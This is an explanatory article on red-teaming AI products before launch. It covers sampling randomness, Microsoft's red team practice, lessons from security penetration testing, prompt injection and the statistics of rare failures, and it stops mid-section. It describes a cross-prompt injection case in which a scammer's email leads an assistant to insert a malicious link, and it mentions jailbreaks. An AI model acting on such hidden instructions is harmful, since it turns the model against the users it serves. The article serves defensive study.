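# Red-teaming AI products before launch: what it takes from security testing and why failures that occur only sometimes need systematic search

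## What does it mean to red-team an AI product before launch?

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its failures before others do. An AI red team may test a chatbot, an image generator or an assistant that sends email for its user. A failure here is an output or action that meets a stated criterion for unacceptable behaviour, such as medical advice that could injure someone or a private file sent to a stranger. Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)*, trace the practice to American military simulations of the 1960s, in which a red team played the adversary and a blue team defended. Computer security specialists later adopted the practice, and AI developers borrowed it from them.

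Unlike most software, an AI product can give a harmless answer to the same request many times and a harmful one once, even though nobody has changed the product. This happens because of how language models generate text.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token can be a word, part of a word or a single character; Anthropic's *Glossary* gives an average of about 3.5 English characters per token for its model Claude. At each step, the model computes a score for every token it could write next. The software around it converts these scores into probabilities and picks one token at random, weighted by those probabilities. The software adds that token to the text, and the model computes new scores for the next one.

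A setting called temperature controls how evenly the probabilities spread. If s_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, then the probability of drawing token i is

P_i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T)

where the sum runs over all the candidate tokens. The software company Neo4j gives a worked example with three candidates:

| Temperature | "spaceman" | "toy" | "friend" |
|---|---|---|---|
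| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1.0 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2.0 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

Halving the temperature squares the odds between any two words, so if the odds of "spaceman" over "toy" are about 2.7 to 1 at temperature 1, they are about 7.4 to 1 at temperature 0.5. Halving never changes which word is more likely, and the less likely word can still be chosen. An answer may run to hundreds of tokens, each drawn this way and each affecting the scores of later ones. If a reply to a dangerous request usually opens with a refusal but occasionally opens with a helpful explanation, the rest of the reply will tend to continue as it began.

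The same prompt can produce different answers even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports 80 different answers from 1,000 runs of one prompt at that setting. It traces most of this variation to server traffic. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes with demand. The batch size affects the order in which the computer adds numbers, and because the computer rounds as it adds, a different order can give a slightly different sum. When two tokens are nearly tied, that small difference can decide which one is chosen, and the answers diverge from there.

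Developers often cannot turn down a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are. According to the documentation of LiteLLM, a tool for connecting software to many companies' models, Claude Fable 5.1 rejects any temperature other than the default. A user's error report in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* describes the same restriction on one of OpenAI's models. Answers from these models will therefore keep varying in use, and one safe answer shows a tester only what the model produced that time.

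### The model and the product

The model is the trained network. Developers first train it to predict the next word across a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on examples suited to particular tasks, then adjust it using human ratings of its answers. The product is the model together with its instructions, filters, tools, data and interface. The query is everything the model receives before it answers, including the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, any documents and the user's request. Someone who types a single line into a chatbot has usually written only a small part of the query.

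An AI product's behavior can depend heavily on the software around its model. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells to software developers, comes with safety classifiers, according to Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5*. These are separate programs that can decline requests in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. The developer can arrange for another model to take over a declined request. Two products built on the same model may therefore handle the same dangerous question differently, and in one of them the answer may come from a different model.

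Testing the model alone can turn up a harmful output that a filter would have stopped, and it can miss faults outside the model. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account by Microsoft's AI red team of its own work, describes an AI video service that relied on an outdated video-processing component. An attacker could have used a specially made file to reach the service's internal resources, however well the model behaved. The stakes also depend on the product, because the same model might help a novelist in one and summarise patient records in another.

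*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticises many current efforts for concentrating on models and neglecting the larger systems that contain them. By contrast, models on their own made up 24% of what Microsoft's red team had tested since 2021, according to SC Media's breakdown. The rest were apps and features, plugins and "copilots", Microsoft's name for its AI assistants.

### Red-teaming, benchmarks and beta tests

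Practitioners disagree about what counts as red-teaming. In *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study, those at outsourcing firms described it as simulated attack aimed at technical risks, while others emphasized catching harmful content and compared the job to that of content moderators. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) adds that automated methods have made red-teaming harder to distinguish from benchmarking. The distinction still matters because the two kinds of test answer different questions.

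A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Developers can run it on ten models and rank them, or run it again after each change to see whether anything got worse. But people have to think of the questions beforehand, so a benchmark measures kinds of harm they already know about. Verma and colleagues compare evaluation to running existing software tests, and red-teaming to discovering a bug and writing a new test for it. A red team adapts to whatever it finds, so two teams, or one team testing two products, will not ask the same things, which makes their results harder to compare. Red-teaming also takes far more human effort. A failure that a red team discovers can later become a benchmark question.

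A beta test, or preview, gives a limited number of ordinary users a nearly finished product. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) gives several examples. Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends emails and schedules meetings inside a company's Microsoft accounts, opened to an early-access programme in late March 2026 and to customers generally in June. Copilot Health, which answers health questions using people's own records, went first to selected American adults. Such trials show how people use a product, which testers may guess wrongly. They are poor at finding problems caused by things ordinary users seldom do, including deliberate abuse.

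*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study of human red-teaming, gives a rough measure of how much the topics red teams test can differ from those where users report problems. The study compared samples from three collections of red-team conversations with conversations that real users had flagged for bad behavior. Requests for advice and recommendations accounted for 954 of the 3,165 flagged conversations, but only 88 of about 11,600 red-team conversations. Software and image analysis accounted for 426 flagged conversations and 12 red-team ones, while help with malicious acts accounted for 13 flagged conversations and 871 red-team ones. Some of this difference is by design, because the researchers had told their own red-teamers which rules to try to break. Users also flag refusals and other annoyances as well as dangers, so the figures are a poor guide to which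 failures are worse. But they suggest that a red team left to its usual topics would spend almost no time on the subjects that users complain about most.

### One failure in five parts

Microsoft founded its AI red team in 2018, originally to look for conventional security flaws and ways to fool older machine-learning systems. By October 2024 the team had run more than 80 operations on more than 100 generative AI products. The pace has risen from 67 operations in 2024, according to the technology news site DIGIT, to more than 100 in 2025, by Microsoft's count.

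The team needed a common way to describe what it found across so many different products. Bullwinkel and colleagues divide this description into five parts, which they illustrate with an assistant that summarises a user's email.

- **System:** the whole application under test, here the assistant with its access to the inbox.
- **Actor:** the person whose behaviour the red team imitates, here a scammer who sends the user an email.
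- **Techniques:** what the actor does. The team calls this part "tactics, techniques and procedures", meaning the broad stages of an attack, the methods used and the exact steps needed to repeat it. The scammer hides instructions to the assistant inside the email, a method known as cross-prompt injection.
- **Weakness:** the flaw that lets the attack work. Language models often fail to tell the developer's instructions from text that they are only supposed to read.
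- **Impact:** the harm that follows. The assistant puts a malicious link in its summary, and a user who clicks on it may lose data or install harmful software.

The victim in this example asks the assistant only for a summary, and the scammer never uses the assistant at all. The attack is in the part of the query that neither the developer nor the user wrote. A tester who only typed hostile requests into the chat window would never examine that part.

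Separating weakness from impact also helps with repair, because each can be addressed differently. A developer could train the model to ignore instructions inside emails, or strip links from summaries so that a successful attack does less damage. Impact comes last in the list, but the team recommends starting there when planning an operation, by deciding which harms would matter in the product's actual use and then working backwards to how someone could cause them.

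The actor need not intend any harm. In the email example, a manager's honest message asking a colleague to forward a contract is also an instruction, and an assistant that follows instructions in the emails it reads might act on it. The Microsoft team has run operations with no malicious actor. In one, testers played users in distress, including someone grieving and someone expressing an intention to self-harm, and studied how a chatbot replied over several turns. In another, they asked an image generator for scenes with a secretary and a boss without specifying either person's gender. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand, because a single picture of a female secretary could not reveal a bias.

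Bullwinkel and colleagues think it is probably worse for an ordinary user to come across harmful content by accident than for an adversary to extract the same content on purpose. They don't explain why, but unlike an adversary who wanted the content and worked to get it, an ordinary user has no warning and may well believe it. Even so, most safety research assumes an attacker.

### Between training and release

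Red-teaming usually comes after a developer has a working model and before the public has the product, though the timing varies. Microsoft describes it as the first step in identifying potential harms, followed by measuring and managing the risks. For Browse with Copilot, a feature that lets AI carry out tasks on the web, Microsoft says the developers listed the risks, red-teamed realistic attacks, added protections and then launched a preview.

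The team testing MAI-Image-1, an image generator that Microsoft released in autumn 2025, alternated between attacking the model and improving its safeguards. It first tried hostile prompts on the model without external filters, and some produced harmful images. The team then switched on filters for both prompts and images, tried again with its own collection of adversarial prompts, and added detectors where doubtful cases had slipped through. Next it ran a public benchmark, then a separate child safety review, which found that the model might draw children when nobody had asked for them, for instance in a scene of people on a trampoline. The team made the filter stricter and accepted that it would now block some harmless images too. Testing the model without filters showed what they needed to catch, but the team had to test again with the filters on to learn whether they worked.

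Few releases get a full red-team operation. Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release between July 2025 and June 2026. Its red team, which concentrates on novel and high-impact technology, ran just over 100 operations in all of 2025. The periods differ and one operation can cover several products, but most launches must rely on other checks, including tests by the product teams themselves.

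Internal red teams know the product and can reach parts of it that outsiders cannot. At Microsoft, they only identify risks, which the product teams then have to fix. Outsiders bring knowledge that the company lacks. Over the past year, Microsoft worked with ten firms that specialise in AI risk and red-teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes with expertise in dangers such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Weidinger and colleagues instead recruited 225 people from varied backgrounds, reasoning that members of a group often know best which stereotypes people use against it.

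Automated systems do a growing share of the work. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one model generates attacks, the system under test responds, and another model judges the response. Microsoft's team built an open-source toolkit, PyRIT, for this kind of work and credits it with a major shift away from purely manual probing. People still choose which harms to look for and check the results in specialised fields. The team found automated judges adequate for spotting hate speech or explicit sexual content, but had to ask experts to judge responses about medicine, cybersecurity and weapons.

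## What does AI red-teaming take from security testing, and where does the comparison fail?

Security testing began after people started sharing computers. Early machines ran one person's program to the end before starting the next. In the 1960s, time-sharing systems let many people use one machine at once, with their programs and data together in its main memory. A system at MIT could serve 24 users by 1963. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) traces the American military's concern with computer security to these machines. Universities mainly wanted to stop one user's program from overwriting another's by accident, but the military had to assume that someone might be trying to read secrets. In 1967 Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency told a computing conference that a secure system must treat its users' programs as hostile.

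### Why breaking in and patching fell short

That October the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, set up a task force under Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation. Its classified report, finished in February 1970, extended the rules for classified documents to computers, so that someone cleared only for secret files could not open top-secret ones. The rule was simple but hard to enforce on a computer. The task force noted that an operating system, the software that manages a computer and its users' programs, was too large and complex for anyone to test under every set of conditions.

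The consultant James Anderson led a second study, for the Air Force, whose October 1972 report was more urgent. "Tiger teams" had tried to get round the security controls of existing systems and had succeeded every time. The Air Force could not safely keep information on a machine unless all its users were cleared to see it, and Anderson's panel estimated that the resulting inefficiency cost $100 million a year. The panel thought patching the holes would be difficult, expensive and probably futile.

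Patching the flaws that a tiger team finds leaves an unknown number that it missed. Weissman (1995), in *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems*, calls "hack and patch" a losing approach because an attacker needs only one flaw, while the vendor must fix all of them. A failed attack is also weak evidence that a system is secure, because another team with more time or different skills might succeed.

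Anderson's panel wanted the Air Force to spend $8 million on research into systems built around a security kernel, a small core that contains the security functions. The system's security would then no longer depend on nearly all of its code.

Penetration testing, in which a friendly team attacks a system to find its weaknesses, survived the criticism, and the Defense Department came to require it for its higher security ratings. Weissman defends it on the grounds that ordinary functional tests confirm that the advertised security controls behave correctly, while penetration tests look for capabilities that nobody specified and that the developers often don't know about. Developers don't write tests for capabilities they never imagined.

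### The flaw hypothesis method

By 1973 Weissman, at a Rand spin-off called the System Development Corporation, had worked out a more orderly way to attack a system, called the flaw hypothesis method. Testers propose flaws the system might have, confirm which exist, generalise from those to related flaws, and then eliminate them.

Hebbard, Fishman and colleagues, in *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System*, describe how a graduate class used the method on the University of Michigan's own operating system, MTS. About 25,000 accounts had access to it. The computing centre invited the attack, gave the twelve students its documentation and program code, and sent staff to explain how the parts worked. The students' main goal was to read or change files without permission, and their second was to crash the system or otherwise stop people from using it.

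The students got their ideas for possible flaws from known weaknesses of older systems, unusual or forbidden commands, and their own years of using MTS. Weissman's list of sources also includes unclear parts of the design, odd behaviour and the habits of the people who operate the machine. The students wrote down every suspected flaw, including those that came to nothing, so they could see which parts of the system they had covered.

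To confirm a suspected flaw, a tester first considers whether it makes sense, then checks it against the code and documentation, and tries it on a live machine only if doubt remains. Weissman says that most penetration tests are pencil-and-paper experiments.

One of the confirmed flaws let a user's program write to a protected area of memory where MTS kept records of each user's session, including the user's identity and privileges. The program could not write there directly, but it could call trusted system routines that could. Some of these routines returned several results and stored them at addresses listed by the program. Such a routine first checked that every address lay in the user's own part of memory. But the list was also in that part of memory, so a program could have one result stored over another address in the list after the check. The routine would then store the next result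 at the new address, which could be inside the protected records. The students wrote a small program that successfully exploited the flaw.

The students then found the same fault in several other routines. Its underlying cause was the gap between checking a value and using it, so they looked for more such gaps. They also realised that anyone who could alter the protected records could take on another user's identity or turn off the protection. After that, they stopped exploring what else an intruder could do with the records and looked for other ways to reach them, finding several. They gave little attention to the input and output code, a traditional weak spot, because in MTS an intruder would already have needed control of the machine to exploit it.

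By the time the students published their account, MTS no longer contained any of the known flaws, but the students wrote that no such study can show that it has found every flaw, or even a given fraction of them. They thought patching holes was futile in the long run and suggested spending more on detecting break-ins and recovering from them. Even so, they judged the security of MTS excellent, partly because so much effort had turned up only a few critical flaws. That judgment fits poorly with their observation that they were finding flaws at an increasing rate when the course ended.

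### Threat models

A threat model describes who might cause a failure, with what access and effort, and what harm would follow. The Michigan students' model assumed an authorised user who knew MTS well but had no special privileges. Security red teams now profile particular kinds of attacker, including their goals, resources and usual methods, and then imitate them.

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that AI red teams should do the same and often don't. One of their examples is research on jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to produce content its rules forbid. Critics complain that researchers leave the attacker undefined and compete for small gains in attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the system fail. The researchers may never ask whether the attacker could have found the same content with a web search.

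The threat model also affects which tools testers bring, and so what they can find. *AI Red Teaming Design*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), illustrates this with a red team hired by a bank. Lockpicks help to test the doors, but they would look suspicious on someone trying to talk their way past the staff. Similarly, AI testers whose tools only send text to a chat window can find only the failures that such text triggers.

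Threat models carry over to AI well, but they need to include more actors. Ordinary users belong in them, for reasons explained below. Some researchers also include the AI system itself, in case it acts in ways its developers did not intend. Security teams rarely treat the software as the adversary, though Sinha and colleagues see a parallel in the employee who turns against an organisation.

### Attack surfaces

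The attack surface is every place where someone could act on the system. For an AI product, it includes the chat window, the documents the model reads, its training data, the tools it can use and the servers it runs on. This idea from security testing applies completely to AI red-teaming, but AI researchers have so far made little use of it.

A 2025 review by Sinha, Lucassen and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute compared 99 papers on AI red-teaming with 69 on cyber red-teaming. According to a summary by the security company Adversa AI, *What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming*, 93 of the 99 AI papers tested only direct prompts. About 5% looked at the databases from which a product fetches documents, 1% at training data, and none at the infrastructure that runs the model.

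The review also sorted the papers by the stages of work they reported. None of the AI papers mentioned planning before the engagement, scanning, vulnerability analysis or attacks on conventional software, and none of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component. Some of this contrast comes from the definitions of the two groups, because a paper counts as AI red-teaming when it attacks an AI. Published research is also a poor guide to what companies do. An academic with a new attack may need only a model to try it on, whereas a company's red team has a whole product to test. Microsoft's red team found the outdated video component described earlier through ordinary security work, and Microsoft advises AI red teams to keep up basic "cyber hygiene" while they look for new kinds of attack.

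Practitioners have also started to document the missing stages. The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), from the security guidance publisher OWASP, sets out eight phases from planning and reconnaissance to reporting and remediation, and covers applications and agents as well as models. It shows what practitioners recommend, though most of them may do less in practice.

The institute that made the criticism offers a different reply. In *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) describe the review's two main complaints as a narrow focus on the model and a weak connection to real harm. Their remedy, STPA-Sec, starts with the losses people most want to prevent and works back to the actions that could cause them. They tried it in a wargame about a swarm of drones guarding a military base. A blue team used the method to choose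 defences, and a red team with incomplete knowledge of the system used a version of it to design attacks.

The red team came up with 21 attacks, of which the organisers judged 20 relevant and 10 at least partly successful. In one, intruders created ambiguous signals that drew a drone away to investigate while the real threat approached from elsewhere. The drone was doing what its designers wanted, so the attack didn't need to fool the AI into a mistake. A red team that tested only the drone's image recognition would have missed this attack.

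### Independent testers

The blue team in the wargame did not anticipate 11 of the 21 attacks, even though it used the same general method as the red team and knew the system better. This supports the old argument that someone other than the builders should attack a system. Weissman also wanted an impartial team to do the testing, and the Michigan students found flaws that the people who worked on MTS every day had missed.

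Independent testing carries over from security to AI, but outside testers need permission and legal protection. A security red team and its host normally agree beforehand on rules of engagement, which set out what the testers may attack, what they must leave alone and how they will report. These rules can also protect testers who act in good faith from legal trouble. Sinha and colleagues found that the usage policies of leading AI companies often gave no such protection. Some companies now invite outsiders to test their systems. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) announced Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, through which the company works with universities, researchers and regional experts.

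AI testers also need a wider range of knowledge. A good grasp of operating systems was enough for the Michigan students. Sinha and colleagues recommend bringing in psychologists or sociologists when a red team is looking for psychological and social harms, and chemists or virologists when it is testing whether the AI will help with weapons. They also advise protecting testers from disturbing material and offering them support afterwards, which few people testing an operating system would have needed.

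Access to the code helps AI testers less than it helped the Michigan students, who could rule out a suspected flaw in MTS by reading the program. An AI red team may have all of a model's weights and still be unable to tell from them how the model will respond to a given query. The team can check the surrounding software by reading its code, but it has to test most of its ideas about the model by running it.

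### Severity

A security team rates a flaw by how likely someone is to exploit it and how much damage that would do. In MTS the damage was fairly easy to judge. A flaw that let an intruder alter the protected records compromised the whole system, while one that gave the intruder free computer time did not.

AI red teams also need to rank their findings, but the severity scales used in security testing often don't fit, because the seriousness of an answer can depend on who wanted it and why. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, written for the AI company Scale, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) note that the same program can protect a network or break into one, and that most people who ask a model for security help are defenders. They therefore score the user's request separately from the model's response and use both scores to rate the finding. They also count it as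 a failure when a model refuses a legitimate request. For coding agents, which write and run programs, they want experts to judge whether what the agent built is dangerous.

Using two scores is better than using one, but someone still has to judge the purpose of each request. A security team rating a flaw in an operating system can assume that an intruder has no right to the protected files, but a red team testing a model often has to guess a user's purpose from only a few lines of text.

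### Disclosure

Security researchers who find a flaw usually tell the vendor privately, give it time to prepare a fix, and then publish their findings. The AI field has been slow to adopt this practice, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Adversa AI reports that only 8 of the 99 AI papers in the Carnegie Mellon review mentioned responsible disclosure.

Poor coordination can leave a known flaw unfixed in other companies' models. Sinha and colleagues cite a method of extracting training data from a model, which researchers reported to OpenAI. OpenAI patched the vulnerability, but Google later released models that had it too. Companies build their models in similar ways, so a flaw in one may well exist in others, and telling a single vendor is often not enough.

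Disclosure is also based on the assumption that a fix is coming. Many weaknesses of AI models have no known fix, and publishing one of these lets attackers use it while defenders wait. The problem is worse for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because the developer cannot fix the copies other people already have. These models can also be easier to misuse. When Oathout and colleagues tried 1,849 prompts asking for harmful cyber help, the leading open-weight model broke the rules 44% of the time, while every closed frontier model did so less than 16% of the time.

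Sinha and colleagues suggest setting longer disclosure periods for problems without a fix, and reporting a general weakness separately from each specific attack that exploits it. Security databases already make a similar distinction. Others want new disclosure centres just for AI because they think AI flaws differ too much from software flaws for existing centres to handle.

Red teams also have to decide how much to reveal about their instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reviews 228 works, 38 on manual red-teaming and 190 on automated methods. Some published their full prompts, and others withheld them to prevent misuse. Some reports mentioned red-teaming without describing the instructions at all, so readers cannot tell what the testers were looking for. The Michigan students faced an early version of this problem when a flaw they had found leaked during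 the project, and they became more careful about who could see their notes.

### What remains unknown after a finding

The comparison mostly holds, with adjustments, but it is weakest just after a tester finds something. Bullwinkel and colleagues, of Microsoft's red team, point out that conventional security flaws are usually reproducible, explainable and fairly easy to rate. When a prompt produces a harmful answer, the team may not know how likely that is to happen again, why it happened, or whether everyone would agree that it was harmful.

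The first difference is how likely a known flaw is to recur. One flaw in MTS was a rare sequence of instructions that sent the system into an endless loop. Users were unlikely to stumble on it, but once the students knew the sequence, they could reliably crash the machine. A language model may answer a query unsafely once and safely the next time. The safe answer doesn't show that the first result was a mistake, and a tester needs many more repetitions to learn how often the failure occurs. Software can be erratic too, but programmers generally treat that as a defect, whereas developers deliberately build randomness into a language model's answers.

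The missing explanation is a bigger problem for Weissman's method, because generalisation depends on it. The Michigan students knew exactly why their flaw worked, so they knew which other routines to examine and what a repair would have to do. An AI red team may find that one wording gets a harmful answer and a close paraphrase does not, without knowing why. It can still generalise by trying many variations and looking for a pattern, but this is guesswork from examples and can easily miss related failures. Sinha and colleagues note that some conventional software is just as opaque to its testers, for instance when a vendor keeps the source code secret. But the vendor can usually inspect the code and find the cause, which nobody can yet do reliably for a large model.

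People disagree about harm partly because AI products lack a full specification. Weissman defines a flaw in a highly rated system as an exploitable capability that the specification does not mention. This definition works when engineers have written down everything the system should do. For a language model, it would make almost every ability a potential flaw, because the developers never listed the essays, jokes and computer programs the model might write. They trained it on examples because nobody could have written all the rules. An AI red team therefore has to work from a policy about what the product must not do, and there will always be cases the policy's writers did not foresee.

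The comparison with security testing also fits ordinary users poorly. The Michigan students describe the aim of security as raising the "work factor", so that breaking in takes an intruder more effort than it is worth. Bullwinkel and colleagues set a similar aim for AI. This makes sense against a scammer or a spy, who may give up and look for an easier target. But making attacks harder doesn't protect someone who asks a chatbot an innocent medical question and gets dangerous advice. A red team has to look for these cases too, and imitating an attacker is a poor way to find them.

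Walsh and colleagues argue that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws and differ mainly in malicious intent, so correcting a flaw may prevent both. This fits the email assistant, since a scammer's message and a manager's honest one can mislead it in the same way. It fits less well when a model gives a wrong answer about a drug, because there may be no design flaw for an engineer to identify.

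### Why prompt injection differs from SQL injection

The two fields' practices conflict most clearly over prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model reads. It is named after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. A website might insert what a visitor types in a form, such as a surname, directly into a database command. If the visitor types part of a command instead, the database may run it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database treats the text as data, whatever it contains.

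In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argues for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that many security specialists were wrong to assume prompt injection could be cured the way SQL injection can. A developer's instructions and an untrusted email reach the model as parts of one prompt, and today's models do not enforce a security boundary between them. Labelling the email as untrusted and training the model to respect the label may make the attack fail more often, but the model is still not guaranteed to obey. ADS's *NCSC warns mistaking AI vulnerability could lead to large-scale breaches* (2025) summarises the centre's view that people may never be able to rule out prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

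TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* reports the practical advice to treat a language model as a "confusable deputy" and limit what it can do when someone misleads it. The phrase adapts "confused deputy", an old security term for a trusted program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority. One example was the MTS routine that wrote into protected memory for a user. Its programmers could fix it completely by making sure that an address could not change after the check, but a language model has no equivalent line of code to correct.

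If testers report one hidden instruction that works and the developer blocks that wording, they repeat the hack-and-patch cycle that Anderson's panel criticised in 1972. It is more useful for a red team to assume that some injected instruction will eventually succeed and to report what the model could then reach. An assistant that can read email but not send it will do less damage than one that can do both.

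Sinha and colleagues would not call this a complete break with security practice. They point to Spectre, a family of weaknesses in computer processors that nobody can fully patch, and to the protocol that directs traffic between the internet's networks, which is insecure but too widely used to replace. Security engineers manage both by blocking known attacks and adding layers of defence around the weak part, and they can do the same with a language model. But flaws like Spectre are exceptions in conventional software, while prompt injection affects nearly any product whose model reads text from strangers.

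### Is "red-teaming" the right name?

Critics have also asked whether AI companies are using a respected security term for something less rigorous. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues reviewed the research literature and six exercises, including Microsoft's work on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4 and a public event at the hacker convention DEF CON. The exercises varied in their purpose, what they tested, who took part and what the organisers did with the results. Feffer and colleagues concluded that companies may well use red-teaming effectively in private, but that presenting it as a remedy for every AI risk comes close to "security theater", measures that reassure people without making them much safer.

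The six cases are a small sample drawn from public reports and news stories, so companies may have done better work that they never described. But without disclosure, the public has no reason to assume they did. Practitioners have responded mainly by publishing more about their methods and making more modest claims about them. Bullwinkel and colleagues, for example, write that securing AI systems will never be complete. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* favours combining the search for failures with defenders' work to fix them, which some call violet teaming.

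CSET's *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean* objects to the name "red-teaming." In cybersecurity, a red team tries to break into a particular target by any route it can find. The paper cites experts who think that trying out hostile prompts is closer to stress testing, in which engineers push software to its limits. It adds that defining red-teaming by prompts leaves out the many AI systems that don't take written instructions. Weissman called penetration testing a form of stress testing too, so the distinction is less sharp than it sounds. But testing prompts without a target or an attacker in mind loses much of what made the security exercise useful.

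Official definitions have added to the confusion. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, defines the practice as third-party evaluation and treats it as part of software testing, in which engineers have more than forty years of experience. Taken literally, the third-party requirement would exclude Microsoft's own red team, which has probably done as much AI red-teaming as anyone.

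CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* later proposed treating prompt-based testing and traditional security red-teaming as two activities that need different expertise and cannot replace each other. Sinha and colleagues prefer to combine them, because attackers take the easiest route, whether through the model or the software. They add that parts that are safe on their own can be dangerous together. The two positions are close, since a team can include different specialists and still attack one product. For the email assistant, a language model specialist would test whether a hidden instruction can take control of it, and a network specialist would find out where it could then send the user's files.

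## Why does ordinary testing miss failures that occur only sometimes?

A product's answers to the same query vary, so a tester needs to know how often that query leads to a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines the elicitation probability of a query x, written p(x), as the probability that one sampled answer to x is a failure. If p(x) is 0.001, about one answer in 1,000 will be a failure, and a tester who looks at a single answer will almost certainly see a safe one.

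Jones and colleagues found that many queries have a chance of producing a failure that is below 1% but above zero, including some queries that the model nearly always refuses. Most safety tests don't reveal this because they sample only one or a few answers per query and record only whether each one was a failure.

### The chance of at least one failure

Suppose someone sends the same query n times and each answer is independent of the others. One answer is safe with probability 1 − p, so all n are safe with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

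1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is one in 1,000, the chance grows like this:

| Answers sampled | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | 95.0% |

If a product fails once in a thousand answers on average, some runs of 1,000 answers will contain two or three failures and about 37% will contain none. Similarly, a product that fails once in a million queries and answers a million a day will average one failure a day. It will have no failures on about 37% of days, but it will almost certainly fail at least once in a week.

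Real users send different queries, each with its own p(x). To find the chance that every answer is safe, multiply the separate chances together. The chance of at least one failure among the queries x_1 to x_n is then

1 − (1 − p(x_1)) × (1 − p(x_2)) × … × (1 − p(x_n))

A single query can account for most of the risk of failure. Suppose 999 queries each fail once in a million times and one fails once in ten. If each is run once, the chance of at least one failure is about 10.1%, nearly all of it from the last query.

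Very small probabilities also add up over enough queries. Jones and colleagues point out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. A product can therefore show no failures in beta testing and still produce some on the first day of its public release, even if the beta testers used it exactly as later users do.

### What a clean test leaves open

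Testers often have the opposite problem. They have run m random tests, found no failures, and want to know how high the failure rate could still be. The usual approach is to rule out any rate so high that a clean result would have been surprising, meaning that it had less than a 5% chance of happening. The highest rate that remains satisfies

(1 − p)^m = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives m ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

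p ≈ 3/m

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and its limit has 95% confidence. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 operations without a death or complication. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety evidence, describes how regulators apply it to side effects that no patient in a trial experienced.

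By this rule, 1,000 tests without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%. For a product that answers a million queries a day, a 0.3% rate would mean 3,000 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 1,000 tests are too few to show it.

Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, object that people need a best estimate as well as a worst case, particularly when comparing two procedures. They suggest 2/(5m), where m is the number of tests. After 1,000 clean tests this gives 0.04%, or 400 failures a day. This figure is lower because it balances the possible errors differently, not because it draws on more evidence. It may be fine for choosing between two products, but a developer worried about serious harm should care more about the upper limit.

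The limit is also much weaker for any one kind of query. If only 40 of the 1,000 tests were about medicines and none of them failed, the failure rate on that subject could still be as high as 7.5%. Drug-safety specialists make the same calculation for patients of a particular age or gender.

Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure for 95% confidence, or 4.6 million for 99%. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a company that would accept no more than one at-fault crash per 100 million miles from its self-driving car. The company would have to test-drive the car for at least 100 million miles. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A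 single copy would run for more than a million years on average before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

Chatbots are easier to test than aircraft. A query may take only seconds, and a developer can run many at once, so a large company could probably manage 3 million queries. But a person or a program also has to judge every answer, and an agent may work for hours on a single task. The result also applies only to the product tested, so if the company changes the model or its instructions, the old limit may no longer hold.

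### Rare queries and rare outputs

A failure can be rare because few queries cause it, or because any query can cause it but seldom does. Two invented products illustrate the difference. In product A, every query has a 1 in 20,000 chance of failing. In product B, 1 query in 10,000 fails half the time and the rest never fail. Both products average one failure per 20,000 queries, or about 50 a day at a million queries a day.

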